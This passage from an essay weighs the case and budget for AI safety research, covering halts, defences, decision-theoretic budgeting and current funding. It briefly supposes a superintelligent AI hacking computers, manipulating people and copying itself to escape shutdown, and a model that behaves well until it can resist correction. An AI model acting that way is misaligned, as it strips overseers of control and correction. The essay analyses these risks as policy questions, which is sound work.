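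The balance will differ from project to project. Critch and Krueger discuss 29 research directions and the possible harmful side effects of each. They write that their document would have been nearly empty if they had included only directions with no such effects. For example, tools that explain how a system reaches its decisions could help engineers build much more complicated systems. If those tools then failed on the most powerful systems, people would be worse off. Publishing every safety test could also do harm, because developers might learn to pass the tests without making their systems safer.

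The automated researchers present a similar problem, since people could presumably use the same process to improve any ability that has a good test. Chen and colleagues worry that AI's capabilities may improve faster than its safety because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

Nielsen suggests that researchers ask whether their work gives more power to AI companies or helps the rest of society to govern AI and defend itself. The question is useful, but some work does both. For example, if a company learns how to stop its agents from attacking strangers, its product becomes more attractive and the strangers are safer. The danger of speeding up AI is a good reason to choose projects carefully and keep some results private, but not to abandon the whole field.

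### Would a halt or better defences be enough?

The psychologist Steven Pinker has a simple answer to the threat of a malevolent, all-powerful computer: "don't build one". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this as part of what they call the checkpoints argument:

1. Before a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, people would have to pass several checkpoints. They would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons, and fail to switch it off.
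2. At each checkpoint, they would have an opportunity to intervene.
3. Therefore, people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would stop a superintelligent AI once people have built it, because it could break into computers, persuade people to help it, and copy itself so widely that nobody could switch it off. This reply partly follows from their definition of superintelligence, which includes skill at manipulation. People would have a better chance of stopping a less capable system.

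Not building the system is more promising, but it requires people to recognise dangerous AI before it exists and to cooperate in preventing it. Swoboda and colleagues point out that models have gained abilities their developers didn't predict, and that attempts to explain how models work can mislead. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause, but no leading company took part. Research can't make companies cooperate, but it can help people recognise a dangerous system and give them better evidence to agree on.

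The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter, asked for much more in its 2025 statement on superintelligence. The statement, which more than 71,000 people have signed, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can do so safely and stay in control, and until the public strongly supports it. Scientists could hardly reach that consensus without studying the problem, so the ban would be permanent unless it led to safety research.

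Someone who prefers a permanent ban on superintelligence has less use for research on how to control it, and that research would no longer be urgent if everyone obeyed the ban. But governments would still need to know which systems were dangerous enough to forbid and how to catch anyone who built one secretly.

Research can also lead people to stop dangerous work. Some biologists were working towards mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems might not recognise these organisms, which could spread unchecked. According to Nielsen, many of these scientists described the danger in the journal *Science* and publicly gave up the work. They could decide to stop because somebody had studied what the organisms might do.

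Before anyone can slow AI down in an orderly way, someone also has to work out how. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they didn't call for a stop or a pause. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

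Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among the people building AI that progress may soon have to slow, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. According to the statement quoted by Reece (2026), the extra time would be for dealing with new risks, developing security measures and strengthening oversight. An extra year would do little for safety if nobody used it for such work.

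Another approach is to make society harder to destroy. If a cult asked a superintelligent system to design a deadly virus, it would still need to get the virus made. Governments can control the equipment for making DNA, require suppliers to check what their customers order, and have police watch for people who want to cause mass death. The main advantage of these defences over making individual systems well behaved is that they work even if the cult has an AI with no restrictions. Nielsen favours more work of this kind, but he expects it to be extremely difficult and says he doesn't see a complete path to success. A defence against viruses also offers little protection from an AI that gains power through money or persuasion.

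Much of this work is safety research in the broad sense, since Casper and Mindermann include preparing society for failures among the field's four areas. Research on AI systems may still compete with bans and defences, because a government that expects researchers to solve the problem may see less need to do anything else. But this is a reason to be honest about how little researchers have achieved, and none of the alternatives would work well without a better understanding of the danger.

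### Does the research distract from present harm?

Many critics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does, such as spreading false information and invading people's privacy. Swoboda and colleagues set out their argument in roughly this form:

1. Because people talk about existential risk, AI attracts more hype and investment, technology executives dominate the policy debate while asking to regulate themselves, companies direct public discussion towards future risks, and politicians make laws for future AI.
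2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts people from the real harm AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts people from that harm.

Swoboda and colleagues question each of the effects. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this. Executives have also dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing down the risks. Companies still have to worry about present harm. Google, for example, switched off an image generator after it produced inaccurate and biased pictures. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on fake content and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

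They also deny that attention to one problem must come at the expense of another. Interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while people were talking more about extinction, and organisations that work on it continued to receive funding. This is some evidence against a large distraction, but it can't rule one out, because nobody knows how much attention present harm would otherwise have received. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data may do little to prevent a takeover. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in the answer.)

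Even if the argument is sound, its conclusion is about public debate. A politician might use the fear of extinction as an excuse to ignore privacy, but research into why agents disobey instructions doesn't force him to. Some of the research also deals with present harm, since the ten failures Chen and colleagues worked on include social bias and privacy violations.

Other critics think the real problem is people. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty:

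1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human failings, such as recklessness, ignorance and malice.
2. People can therefore reduce the risk by reducing these failings.
3. They already have other good reasons to do so.
4. Therefore, there is little need to spend much on scenarios that involve superintelligence or an AI takeover.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that all AI risk depends on such failings. Several research teams might each act responsibly, and their results could still be dangerous when combined. The critic could answer that failing to coordinate is a human failing too. But if every mistake counts as a human failing, the first premise is true of all technology and doesn't help us decide what to do.

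The conclusion doesn't follow in any case. Drunk drivers cause many crashes, and society should try to stop them, but manufacturers still have to find out what happens to a car in a crash. To know which human failings could lead to an AI catastrophe, someone also has to study how the catastrophe might happen.

### Research that would be worth doing anyway

A much less controversial reason for safety research is that AI which doesn't do what people want isn't very useful. Stuart Russell and others took up this theme in their 2015 agenda *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. A hospital can't rely on a system that invents test results, and a company can't let an agent read its email if any stranger can take control of the agent by sending a message. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible still has good reason to want these problems solved.

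Critch and Krueger believe that most work relevant to human survival is also relevant to smaller problems of safety and ethics. Where they are right, the research can be justified without the danger premise. It may not need money from donors or governments either, because companies will pay to fix faults that lose them customers. Christiano's method made chatbots better behaved and more profitable, and companies adopted it readily.

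Companies have less reason to pay for research on faults that their customers don't notice. Customers would be happy with a model that behaves perfectly until it is powerful enough to resist correction. Companies also have less reason to pay for research on harm to people who aren't customers, such as the victims of a virus designed with an AI's help. The case for studying these dangers still depends on believing that they are credible.

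## How much research can be justified without numbers?

A government that accepts the bridging principle should pay for some research on preventing an AI catastrophe, but the principle doesn't specify whether that means hiring one researcher or ten thousand. A donor also can't use it to decide whether to choose AI safety over malaria. Setting a budget or ranking causes seems to require an estimate of what the money would achieve, even if no one writes it down.

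### Do consistent choices bring the estimates back?

Suppose officials believe that another $1 billion of AI safety research would lower the chance of a disaster that kills all 330 million Americans by 1 in 100,000. That would save 3,300 lives in expectation. They refuse to fund it, but they spend $1 billion on road improvements that save 100 lives, at $10 million each. Moving the money to safety research would save 33 times as many lives in expectation. If they still refuse, either they don't believe the 1 in 100,000 figure or they care much less about deaths from AI than about deaths on the road.

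Decision theorists have proved general results of this kind, called representation theorems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about gambles with known odds, and it has four axioms:

- **Completeness:** Given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
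- **Continuity:** If she prefers A to B and B to C, there are some odds at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- **Independence:** If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.

Anyone who satisfies all four chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. The utilities come from continuity. For example, the homeowner's utility of 99.9 for paying the premium means that she finds paying it exactly as good as a gamble with a 99.9% chance of a year with no fire and no premium and a 0.1% chance of losing the house uninsured.

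Nobody knows the odds of an AI catastrophe, so a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954 is more relevant. It derives the probabilities from a person's choices too. In plain words, his axioms are:

- She can rank all possible acts, and her ranking is transitive.
- If two acts have the same result in some circumstances, what that result is doesn't affect which act she prefers.
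- How she ranks outcomes doesn't depend on the circumstances in which she gets them.
- Which of two events she would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize.
- She prefers at least one outcome to another.
- She can divide the possibilities so finely that changing what happens in any one of the pieces would not reverse her preference between two acts.
- If she likes an act at least as much as every result another act could have, she likes it at least as much as the other act.

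For example, someone might refuse to say how likely advanced AI is by 2050. But she might still be willing to choose between a bet that pays $100 if it arrives by then and a bet that pays $100 if a ball drawn at random from an urn is black. If 3 of the urn's 100 balls are black and she prefers the bet on AI, she is treating the chance of advanced AI by 2050 as more than 3%.

This method works less well for extinction, because nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out. Money is useful if humanity survives but worthless if it doesn't, which violates Savage's third axiom.

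The theorems also apply only to people who satisfy the axioms, and people can have respectable reasons not to. Most people's bets on Ellsberg's urn violate Savage's second axiom, and Buchak's cautious chooser violates independence. Many people also violate completeness. For example, a donor may be unable to say whether $1 million would do more good in safety research or in malaria prevention. If she were indifferent, adding $1,000 to the malaria grant would make her prefer it. If it doesn't, she has no ranking of the two grants to represent with numbers.

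A person can satisfy the axioms without calculating anything, like the homeowner who bought insurance because her father always did. The theorems don't require vast utilities either. A person can satisfy the axioms while caring only about people now alive. Peter Fishburn later proved that Savage's full set of axioms requires utilities to have an upper and a lower limit, although the limits can be very far apart. A person who is certain that AI is harmless can also satisfy the axioms and spend nothing on safety. The axioms can show that her choices conflict, as the officials' choices did, but not what budget she should start from.

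### Three scenarios and three budgets

Suppose a government can spend nothing, $10 billion or $100 billion on safety research. AI may pose no danger, a danger that research can reduce, or a danger that research can't reduce. Without research, a disaster would cost $1,000 billion. If research can reduce the danger, spending $10 billion cuts the damage to $400 billion and spending $100 billion cuts it to $280 billion. The table gives the total loss in billions of dollars, including research spending.

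| Budget | No danger | Danger that research can reduce | Danger that research can't reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $10 billion | 10 | 410 | 1,010 |
| $100 billion | 100 | 380 | 1,100 |

Let q be the probability of the middle scenario. An expected-utility maximiser who measures utility in dollars prefers the smaller budget to nothing if

600q > 10

or if q is above about 1.7%. Going from the smaller budget to the larger one prevents another $120 billion of damage and costs another $90 billion, so it is worthwhile only if

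120q > 90

or if q is above 75%. She therefore chooses $10 billion whether she thinks the middle scenario has a 2% chance or a 70% chance. Her choice doesn't depend on how she divides the remaining probability between the other two scenarios, because research only costs money in both. Someone who is sure that AI is harmless and someone who is sure that we're doomed would both spend nothing.

If the disaster is 100 times as bad, costing roughly what the whole world produces in a year, the smaller budget is worthwhile when q is above 1 in 6,000, and the larger one is better still when q is above 0.75%. The higher stakes matter a great deal to whether the government should spend $100 billion, but little to whether it should do some research, which was already a good idea at 2%.

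### Acceptable in most scenarios

Robust satisficing is a rule for choosing between options when people can list the possible scenarios but can't say how likely each one is. They choose the option that does acceptably well across the widest range of scenarios, even if it isn't the best in any of them. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines a version that researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed for long-term planning. In one study, Robalino and Lempert compared taxes and subsidies for reducing greenhouse gases in 1,611 simulated futures. They measured each policy's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best policy in the same future.

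Suppose the government will accept a regret of up to $50 billion. Spending nothing is acceptable in two of the three scenarios, but its regret in the middle one is $620 billion. The $100 billion budget is acceptable only in the middle scenario. The $10 billion budget has regrets of $10 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion, so it is acceptable in all three and the government chooses it.

This choice depends on the limit set for acceptable regret. If the limit is $20 billion, the $10 billion budget ties with spending nothing. If the limit is $100 billion, that budget ties with the larger one. Mogensen and Thorstad found no details in the RAND literature on how to decide what counts as small regret, and they argue against using regret to define what is acceptable.

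The rule also ignores how badly an option fails. If the disaster is 100 times as bad and the limit is still $50 billion, the smaller budget and spending nothing are each acceptable in two scenarios, so they tie, even though spending nothing loses about $60 trillion more in the middle scenario. Mogensen and Thorstad allow that people might settle ties on other grounds, but this one seems hard to settle without considering the size of the loss.

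Mogensen and Thorstad compare the rule to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. In their example, 60% of voters prefer a mixture of taxes and subsidies and 40% prefer taxes alone. If the ballot lists two versions of the mixture and each voter has one vote, the mixture's supporters may split evenly, and taxes alone will win with 40%. Under approval voting, most of them would vote for both versions. Similarly, if a government compares budgets by counting the scenarios in which each is acceptable, "no research" won't win just because the government listed several research budgets that split the support.

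But counting scenarios may reintroduce probabilities. Exactly one of the three scenarios is true, and counting each once looks a lot like giving each a one in three chance. Mogensen and Thorstad think this worry is hard to avoid. They see a possible answer if the rule counts sets of probabilities instead of scenarios, because none of the sets has to be the correct one if the evidence doesn't support precise probabilities.

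### Several perspectives

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Karnofsky describes another way to decide without relying on one estimate. A sequence thinker makes her best guess about each step of an argument and accepts the conclusion they lead to. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives and limits the influence of the uncertain ones, however extreme their conclusions. For example, a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising.

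Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does basic research towards settling space. His sequence thinker halves her estimate for the vaccines twice. She reduces her estimate for the space research by successive cuts of 95%, 75%, 80% and 95%, which leave 1/8,000 of the original. Even after these cuts, the space charity wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high as the vaccination charity's, and it easily could be if it counts future lives in Bostrom's way. The cluster thinker treats the calculation as one point in favour of the space charity, but she chooses the vaccination charity because it is the better organisation, has more expert support and belongs to a class of charities with a better record.

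This differs from Karnofsky's earlier method of adjusting an estimate towards a prior, because the cluster thinker may never reach a final estimate. She has to tolerate some odd results; for example, she might give "this charity is better run" as much weight as "that charity's goal is 200 billion times as important".

When choosing among the three budgets, a cluster thinker might note that the calculation supports some research for almost any q, that many experts are worried, and that engineers have made other dangerous technologies safer by studying them. She would also consider it unusual to put $100 billion into a field that has never managed close to that much. She would probably choose $10 billion, but another cluster thinker could weigh the same points differently and choose a different budget.

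Cluster thinking gives only a partial ranking of causes. If one cause looks better from every perspective a person takes seriously, she can rank it higher without numbers. Safety research surely ranks above repainting a finance ministry that doesn't need it, but it doesn't clearly rank above malaria prevention, which has much better evidence that it saves lives. Karnofsky expected GiveWell to recommend giving to several causes without ever settling the questions that could prove one of them best, which is reasonable when causes can't be ranked.

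### The next good project

Research funders seldom calculate how many lives a proposal will save. They ask whether the question is important, whether the method could answer it, whether the team is competent and whether a negative result would be informative. A government could fund safety research in the same way. It would start with the best proposals and stop when the next one looked worse than the research it turns down in other fields. If good proposals ran out after $6 billion of the $10 billion, it would keep the rest.

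This method sets a budget without estimating the probability of catastrophe or putting a price on a life. The danger premise explains why the subject matters, and ordinary scientific judgement determines how much work on it is worth paying for. The budget also changes with events. For example, it would grow if researchers discovered a good new way to detect deception in AI systems, because more projects would be worth funding.

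However, the government would stop at the same point whether the danger threatened a thousand people or everyone. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments paid companies to make vaccines before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. This was wasteful by ordinary standards, because some doses might have been useless, but a few months' delay would have been far worse. Someone who thinks AI is as urgent should accept weaker projects, but she needs some idea of the size of the danger to decide how much weaker.

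| Method | Choice in the example | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising expected utility | $10 billion if q is between 1.7% and 75% | The size of the disaster and the effect of more research |
| Robust satisficing | $10 billion | The limit on regret and the list of scenarios |
| Cluster thinking | Probably $10 billion | The weight of each perspective |
| Funding the next good project | $6 billion, if good proposals run out there | The supply of proposals and the standard |

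The methods agree on a moderate budget partly because, in the example, the first $10 billion is very effective and the next $90 billion much less so. If the first $10 billion achieved nothing and only a huge programme worked, the expected-utility maximiser would fund either the whole programme or none of it, and the rule of stopping at the first poor project would end funding before it achieved anything.

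### How far the estimates move

People who do calculate face a similar difficulty. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, which a student at the University of Pennsylvania published in 2026, estimates how much good one more early-career researcher would do. Its main inputs are:

- a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe
- a 5% relative reduction in that risk each time the total amount of safety research doubles
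- 1.7 years of full-quality research by the student, added to a total of about 15,000
- a 30% chance that nobody equally good would have done the work instead
- 90 billion people at stake, including future generations, with a discount for other ways they might die out

Adding 1.7 years to 15,000 is about 0.000164 of a doubling, so a simple version of the calculation is

0.0075 × 0.05 × 0.000164 × 0.3 × 90,000,000,000 ≈ 1,660 lives

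That is worth about $6.6 million at $4,000 per life, the price the student uses for GiveWell's top charities. The student's calculator includes more components and produces a value of $13.6 million for the whole career. The career lasts 3.6 years because, in the model, advanced AI then makes further work pointless. To do as much good by donating, the student would have to give GiveWell's charities about $5.1 million a year.

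In May 2026 a reader pointed out that the 0.75% was a mistake. The forecasting group the student had credited with it had said 25%. Using 25% and changing nothing else, the answer would be about $170 million a year. Using the 0.38% that a panel of superforecasters gave, it would be about $2.5 million. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive would reduce the original answer to roughly $450,000, which is still more than most people could donate.

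Nobody has measured how much research reduces the risk, and the student admits making up that input. According to the post, lowering it from 5% to 3% would cut the answer to $1 million a year, though simple scaling gives about $3 million. A reader also objected that the model leaves out the possibility that safety research does harm. The student suggested a 90% chance that each doubling cuts the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. Each doubling would then cut the risk by 8% on average. With even odds, the average effect would be zero, and no number of future people could make the career worthwhile. The student now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

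Another estimate shows more clearly which input matters most. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives a low figure of 830 years of life saved per researcher and a middle figure of 5 million:

| | Low | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life at stake | 83 billion | 500 billion |
| Chance that research helps | 1% | 50% |
| Reduction in risk if it helps | 1% | 5% |
| Researchers | 10,000 | 2,500 |
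| Years saved per researcher | 830 | 5 million |

The middle answer is about 6,000 times the low one. The number of researchers accounts for a factor of 4 and the years at stake for a factor of 6. The remaining factor of 250 comes from the two guesses about whether research works. Dividing the total benefit by the number of researchers gives the average benefit per researcher, but the next researcher may add less if the others have already taken the best projects.

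Arguments that avoid estimates rely on the same judgement about whether research works as arguments that use them, only in a vaguer form. A better answer to whether research works would therefore help both kinds of argument much more than a better estimate of how many people might live in the future.

### What people spend now

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, lists the main donors to AI safety. Its figures add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026. More than half of the 2026 money comes from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money may be counted twice because some donors give through others. The list also leaves out governments and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, so total spending is probably higher.

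Shulman and Thornley proposed spending up to $10 billion on AI over a decade, or $1 billion a year. Donors alone may exceed that rate in 2026, although Shulman and Thornley had government money in mind. In about two thirds of Jones's simulations, the best amount was at least 1% of national output, which for the United States is roughly $300 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley were looking for spending that would pay for itself, while Jones was looking for the best amount. But Jones's figure is about 300 times theirs, so people could reach opposite conclusions about whether present spending is enough, depending on which calculation they used.

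The supply of good projects is better evidence of whether the field needs more money. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invites people to start new safety organisations because there are "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". This suggests that the funder has more money than good projects to spend it on. Yet applications to MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, are growing 1.8-fold each year, while the number of people working in the field grows only 1.25-fold. It may be that many people want to do the research but there are too few organisations to employ and supervise them. More money would then help mainly if it went to building those organisations, and the field could usefully spend more as they grew.

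The available money may soon grow much faster. Anthropic's shares began trading in autumn 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their stakes, worth $112 billion at the initial price. Much of this may go to other causes, such as global health, and many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects, warned that giving money away well is hard. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, runs on a $36 million grant. The founders' promised donations would pay for more than 3,000 grants of that size.

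Funding for safety research could also disappear. Austin Chen, who founded the funding platform Manifund, asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. He suspects that several of the field's largest donors have much of their wealth in AI. One commenter suggested that the loss might not matter so much, because safety funding may be worth less if AI has slowed down.
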